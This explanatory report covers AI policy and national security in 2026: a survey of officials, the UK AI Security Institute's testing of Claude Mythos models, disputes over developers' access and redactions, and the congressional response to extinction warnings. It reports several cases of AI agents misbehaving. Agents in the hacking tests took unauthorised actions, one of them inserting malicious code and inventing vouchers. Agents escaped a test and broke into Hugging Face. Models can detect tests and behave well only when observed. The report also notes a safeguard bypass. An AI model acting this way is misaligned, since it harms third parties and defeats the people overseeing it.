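On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities led Trahan to join Obernolte. About three weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began asking people who work on national security what they thought of advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 of them.

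The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, funded the work. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Almost half of this group had served in the Defense Department, a third in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress.

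Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the 111 respondents a cross-section of the national security establishment, but acknowledge that the sample is not representative and may include too many people who already consider AI important. Of the respondents, 85% worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. The survey's percentages therefore describe this group and not officials in general. The survey is better evidence for claims that need support from only a few people in a position to know, such as the claim that the government cannot test the AI systems it buys.

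### Timelines and loss of control

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
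| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority put it below 1% |

Most respondents thought loss of control was more likely than mass death. While 87% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, only 26% gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Some pictured loss of control as a slow process in which people hand over more and more decisions and lose the skill to take them back. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

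The finding that drew the most attention was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their exact estimates of the risk might have been slightly below their limits. The other 25 (45% of the 56) clearly thought the risk was too high.

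The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity made the results sound more alarming than they were. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although a median of 33% means the typical respondent thought it probably would not. A legislator's aide who read only the press release would have been misled.

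### Missing expertise

Among respondents, 59% named speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% named coordination between government and companies. In their written answers, many described a shortage of people who understand the technology. One cited a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", and another thought policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several connected this shortage to dependence on companies. Officials who cannot evaluate a model themselves have to accept what its developer tells them, and one respondent warned that companies could use this to put profit before the public interest.

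Respondents disagreed about which mistakes this dependence produces. Some complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Others thought that officials underestimate how fast AI is improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Both can be true, because an official without independent information might believe an exaggerated sales pitch and also miss an ability the company has not mentioned.

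It is unclear how common these complaints were. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help find themes in the written answers, checked the results by reading them, and mostly give no counts. Respondents also described other people's ignorance more than their own. But most of the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 said that they themselves felt poorly informed about AI, so the complaint does not come only from specialists who look down on their colleagues.

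### How Britain's AI Security Institute works

Governments have tried to reduce their dependence on companies by testing models themselves, and Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and later became a directorate of the science and technology department. It hires researchers who could work for AI companies, and some previously did, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining as research director in 2024.

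The institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release, so it relies on companies to cooperate. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it had not released, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company changed its defences in response. Testing before release matters because the developer can still fix what the testers find.

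The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute's tests of hacking ability have become harder. In 2023 researchers mostly questioned chatbots. They later set "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They now also build simulated company networks, where a model has to combine dozens of steps into one attack. The institute also studies risks such as AI's ability to persuade people. It publishes many of its results as blog posts and academic papers, and collects broader findings in its Frontier AI Trends Report.

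### CAISI, the American counterpart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Like the British institute, it tests models that companies submit voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. Congress initially provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had given its taskforce.

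In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but changed its mind while he was starting the job. It then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

The US government has more influence over developers than CAISI's powers alone would give it, because the leading companies are American and want government contracts and goodwill. Ticong reports that after a government review, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, a successor to the April model, to selected American organisations. Outsiders cannot judge how well such reviews work. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the administration had declined to publish its AI security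 framework, and that groups from both left and right had asked for its release. Britain's institute has less leverage, but it publishes results, so outsiders can see much more of its work.

### From a test to a minister's letter

The British institute published its results on Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The researchers estimated that the same attack would take a person 20 hours.

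The AI Security Institute noted that the simulated network was poorly protected, that nobody was defending it, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Two days later, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models could increasingly do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The accompanying press notice cited the institute's analysis (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The ministers asked company boards to take responsibility for cybersecurity and follow existing government guidance (Cyber Exchange,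 *AI cyber threats*, 2026). In a speech the next week, Jarvis again mentioned the test and said that Kendall was meeting major firms (UK government, 2026).

Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos had alarmed the government before the test results came out. Business Today (2026) reported on the day of the results that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, were already discussing Mythos with government cybersecurity experts. Ministers learned from the test how much of the announcement to believe.

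The question was in dispute because Anthropic's rivals and some outside experts thought the company was exaggerating. OpenAI's Sam Altman called "fear-based marketing" an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. The research group Epoch AI describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests and had not caused a disaster. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought the institute's evaluation supported a position between hype and dismissal. Ministers could rely on their own staff to judge this instead of choosing between two companies that compete for the same customers.

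Kendall told reporters in late April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). British officials also prepared to arrange supervised access to Mythos for banks, so that the banks could use it to find their own weaknesses, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). In June the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England about frontier models (Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026)).

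Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary in Washington, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Transformer reports that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite that label. The agency that helps protect civilian networks reportedly had no access to it.

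Most of these measures were meant to protect potential victims or give governments and banks access to the model. None of the British measures required anything of Anthropic or any other developer. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with hacking abilities close to those of Mythos Preview, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal method of bypassing the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version to confirm this.

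### When a developer says no

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The Financial Times reported that the decision had caused concern inside the government. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Semafor describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side said the relationship was over.

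Anthropic allowed only selected American organisations to use Mythos 5.1, but this does not fully explain its refusal, because the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was under similar restrictions. In August the institute had disclosed that AI agents in its hacking tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside testing.

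The incident may have influenced the decision about Mythos 5.1, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The incident showed that testing models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute halted its riskiest hacking tests, restricted agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

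Anthropic let METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine Mythos 5.1 before release, but denied the British government this access. METR had ten business days with the model and received its scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

### What a test result can tell an official

Some models can recognise a test, so officials can rely on some results more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown it can do so, whether or not it detected that the network was fake, so test awareness casts doubt only on failures. Awareness is a greater problem in tests of good behaviour, because a model that detects the test can follow rules it would break elsewhere. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80%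 for Mythos 5, but warned that the test did not predict behaviour in the real world.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Those rates mean growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate. In April Mythos Preview had failed to complete the institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but within months a newer version completed all of the institute's simulations.

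Legislators may also find it hard to question the people who do the testing. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July for an inquiry into AI and work. It waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting (*Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026)). The institute reports to ministers, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995, worked for legislators.

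### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even evaluators with unusually good access may be unable to share what they learn. On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the early stage of recursive self-improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

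METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Over a two-year Congress, a rate 1.3 times as fast would produce as much progress as 2.6 years at the earlier rate, and a rate three times as fast would produce as much as six years.

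Narrowing that range would require seeing the evidence, much of which is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list in general terms what it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

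Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions. If its researchers have found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would speed up every competitor, which someone worried about catastrophic risk should not want. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which redactions serve safety and which serve the business. The reason also applies only to publication, and would not justify withholding the evidence from a government evaluator legally bound to keep it confidential.

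In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to that threshold the company thought it might be.

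In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A legislator who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Some assessments involve less secrecy. When METR studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it reported that the text noted every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions. The speed of AI research may be more commercially sensitive than the behaviour of agents. If so, outsiders will know least about any acceleration in AI research, which is the development that could leave governments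 the least time to act.

### Whether in-house experts make officials independent

Supporters of government testing argue that officials with their own experts no longer have to take a company's word. The April results support this argument. British ministers learned within a week that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview had substance, and that the tests did not show it could defeat a well-defended network. A company selling the model, or a rival trying to play it down, would have had little reason to report both findings.

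Critics reply that experts can still end up serving the industry they examine. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for an AI company or may want to. Excluding them would make the testers less competent, but hiring them creates ties that the public may not see. The American decision to drop Burns at the last minute shows that an industry background can also make a government distrust a candidate.

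Such ties have caused trouble in Britain. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley Park summit, took a senior role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent a letter asking what assessment of conflicts of interest had preceded the decision to let him do both, and how the government would stop valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford resigned from ARIA. A letter from Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between public posts and technology companies. Neither letter accused Clifford of wrongdoing, and ARIA does not test models, but the same questions would arise if a senior government tester took a job with a developer.

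Voluntary access gives evaluators a reason to soften their findings even if no tester ever changes jobs, because a company they embarrass may not give them its next model. So far evaluators have not been noticeably timid. The British institute published the incident involving Mythos 5, and in May METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access that autumn, which suggests that criticism does not always lead to a loss of access. But weeks after reporting the incident, the institute lost its early access to Mythos 5.1, and other evaluators may suspect a connection whether or not there was one.

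A legal right to examine models would remove that pressure, and one proposal in Congress would even place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such a law would not settle where the evaluators should come from or whether they could later work for the companies they had examined.

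## Washington's response to the warnings of September 2026

Two months before METR reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, several of the company's employees publicly warned about where that speedup could lead. Within a week of the warnings, the heads of rival companies had endorsed slower development, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, and President Trump had dismissed the issue as a "hoax".

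### What members of Congress had said before

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough picture of Congress before the warnings. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. The post describes a review, costing a few hundred dollars, in which the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

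Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The reviewer concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and listed 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, talked mainly about losing a race to China. That leaves 14 of 535 legislators who had publicly treated AGI as a real prospect and shown some concern about its safety, and the reviewer was unsure about a few of them.

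The reviewer checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy. The review covers only what members said in public, which is a bigger limitation. One commenter who works in politics warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

The reviewer also claims that "those who know the technology fear it", because three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. But the reviewer looked for technical training only among the worried members. A proper test would count how many of all the members with such training were worried. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is not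 on the list of 21. Beyer began his studies late in his career, so his interest in AI may have led to the training rather than resulted from it.

### Five days in September

The warnings followed several AI accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic had also reported a similar incident.

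Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September after four months there. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems (Agence France-Presse, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, eNCA, 2026). He suggested a pause in development as a possible solution.

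Several current Anthropic employees backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years. These posts are good evidence that some people at a leading company hold this belief, but they do not show how many colleagues share it or whether it is correct.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already expressed this belief in 2023, when they signed the extinction statement. But Coxon had no product to promote and gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, so his warning was harder to dismiss as marketing. The Hugging Face break-in also gave politicians a recent event to point to, which the 2023 signatories could not offer.

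On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action. Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

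On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower, coordinated development. His two main reasons were AI's ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face incident, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). He also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

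A second article, Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), says that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Some endorsements were firmer than others. Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which was one part of Amodei's plan. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed more work. None of the replies specified when or by how much a company would slow down.

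*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

Sanders had meanwhile invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Cotra could tell senators what the agents had actually done, the kind of account that few previous briefings on loss of control could offer. But the list included no prominent sceptic, and the briefing lasted only an hour. Because it was private, there is no public transcript of senators' questions, as there is for the 2023 hearings.

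### Legislators who doubted the warnings

Some legislators thought Coxon was mistaken. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same Democrat still wanted a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to study the subject at length when such a panel could do it. The member was frankly describing cue-taking, and the remarks also show how a member can reject a warning without having examined the argument for it.

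House Speaker Mike Johnson said that concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, but his main argument was about China. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". That argument does not depend on the risk being small, since someone who feared superintelligence could also fear that China would build it first.

Moran took a middle position. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking, although his bill with Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be shut down. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax but wanted the industry to design its own rules first. Congress could then turn some of them into law.

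The members who wanted action had different reasons. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing on frontier model testing, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Only model testing was close to what Coxon had warned about.

### Why no law followed that month

When Congress returned on Monday 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the lack of time was one reason he did not expect a vote.

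Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle, though it was the most obvious one. Congress can move quickly when its leaders agree, as it did in March 2020, when it passed a very large pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Congress also returned to Washington after the November 2026 election, but by 4 December it had not passed a law on frontier AI.

House leaders mattered more because they decide which bills get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. One would have required developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The only related measure Speaker Johnson planned to bring to a vote that week dealt with data centres. He said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according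 to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Trump also opposed legislation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Republican leaders had little reason to spend their last days before an election on a bill that Trump would probably veto.

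Agreement was slower because AI affects defence, employment, energy and consumer protection, which different committees handle. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to cover these areas together, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Solender found wide support for the idea, but some members worried that it would take work away from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority.

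There were also several bills for alarmed members to support, rather than one. In the House, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five original cosponsors, and Lieu and Moran had their kill switch bill. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had run the 2023 hearings together, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

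John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By 15 September, Thune and his colleagues had not published a text. Thune called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get any traction.

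The senators' talks divided supporters of regulation. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself, as Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

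Safety and consumer groups asked for much the same in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They demanded binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and the signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. A bill that met these demands would probably have lost the support of the Republicans who wanted industry to take the lead. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it, but the senators' difficulties suggest he was too optimistic. The companies agreed that there should be rules but disagreed, even among themselves, about what the rules should require.

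### What the companies stood to gain

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI and now co-chaired his science council, suspected the companies' motives. In July he had accused Anthropic of trying to discredit Chinese open-source models because it "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). After Amodei's essay, he told the companies to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to keep developers in check.

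This is a charge of regulatory capture. An approval system has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and months of delay, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can bear more easily than a new competitor. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), a sympathetic account on a conservative news site, reports Sacks's argument that no company needs Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, but less clear for companies that agree to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals and nobody knew whether the government would allow this one.

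ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, examines the companies' interests more broadly. Both were preparing to sell shares on the stock market and needed new capital. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In a shorter version, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), the financial analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that a reputation for safety attracts investors and suppliers of computing power, which creates "a wall or a moat" against smaller companies.

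Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the 2023 objection that talk of extinction is a distraction, and gave military use of AI as an example of a neglected harm. She thought the distraction put the companies in a more comfortable position. Events in Congress only partly support her. The only measure Johnson planned to bring to the House floor that week concerned data centres, one of the companies' present-day controversies. The warnings also drew attention to the industry's recent hacking incidents, since Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face.

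Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is accurate, since it endorsed California's SB 53 and cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047, but it did not address whether the regulation it wants would also suit its business. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement because the company gives something up, though the spokesperson did not say in the article how long the pause would last.

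On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

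If Hashim is right, the draft supports a slightly different charge of capture from the one Sacks made. Sacks feared that leading companies would obtain strict rules that only they could afford, while Hashim describes a leading company seeking mild rules that could prevent stricter ones later. OpenAI's support for the Senate talks also fits Hashim's version better. The original FRONTIER Act is a poor example of the danger Sacks described, because it scaled its duties to a developer's size and focused on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

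None of these motives makes the warnings false. A company can profit from describing a real danger, so a legislator who thinks the companies are self-interested still has to decide whether the danger exists. Coxon's motives are also hard to explain by profit, and the Associated Press acknowledged that the companies' aims might differ from his. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), but he had interests of his own, since he invested in technology companies and advised a president who opposed new rules.

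### The White House's own measures

Although Trump dismissed the danger, his administration had been supervising AI companies more closely for months. In June he signed an order asking companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) describes this as a sharp change of position. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models, though outsiders doubted it would have much effect.

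On 29 September, AI executives whom Trump and Johnson had invited to Washington signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. The new term could confuse the debate over catastrophic risk, because a voter who hears that Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban covers every chatbot.

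On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The arrangement is close to what Trahan had warned against three weeks earlier, when she argued that AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, where the public could watch it, and not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

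*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The safety groups' letter had demanded outside audits, and the administration acted on that demand faster than Congress. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose one that is unlikely to embarrass it, and a later president could end the requirement because it rests on executive power. The administration was therefore willing to exert control when it could decide how, and its opposition in September was mainly to a law that would bind it as well as the companies.

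### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

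The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Companies also have legitimate secrets, as Anthropic argued about its redactions in METR's report.

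The timing was still awkward for OpenAI, because four weeks earlier Altman had promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Such access is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. The dismissals matter to legislators too, because much of what they learned about the industry that autumn came from people inside it. If other employees conclude that speaking candidly could get them fired, Congress will depend more on what companies choose to disclose.

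### Three bills by December

Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress as of 4 December, none of which had become law. Their count excludes the Thune-Klobuchar bill. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, though the two were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

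Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican backers | None | None | One |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
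| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The regulator could set them |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The requirement to test models before internal use is also relevant to self-improvement, since a company could use a model to speed up its own research long before selling it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It therefore combines government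 approval with liability, which Sacks had wanted instead of approval.

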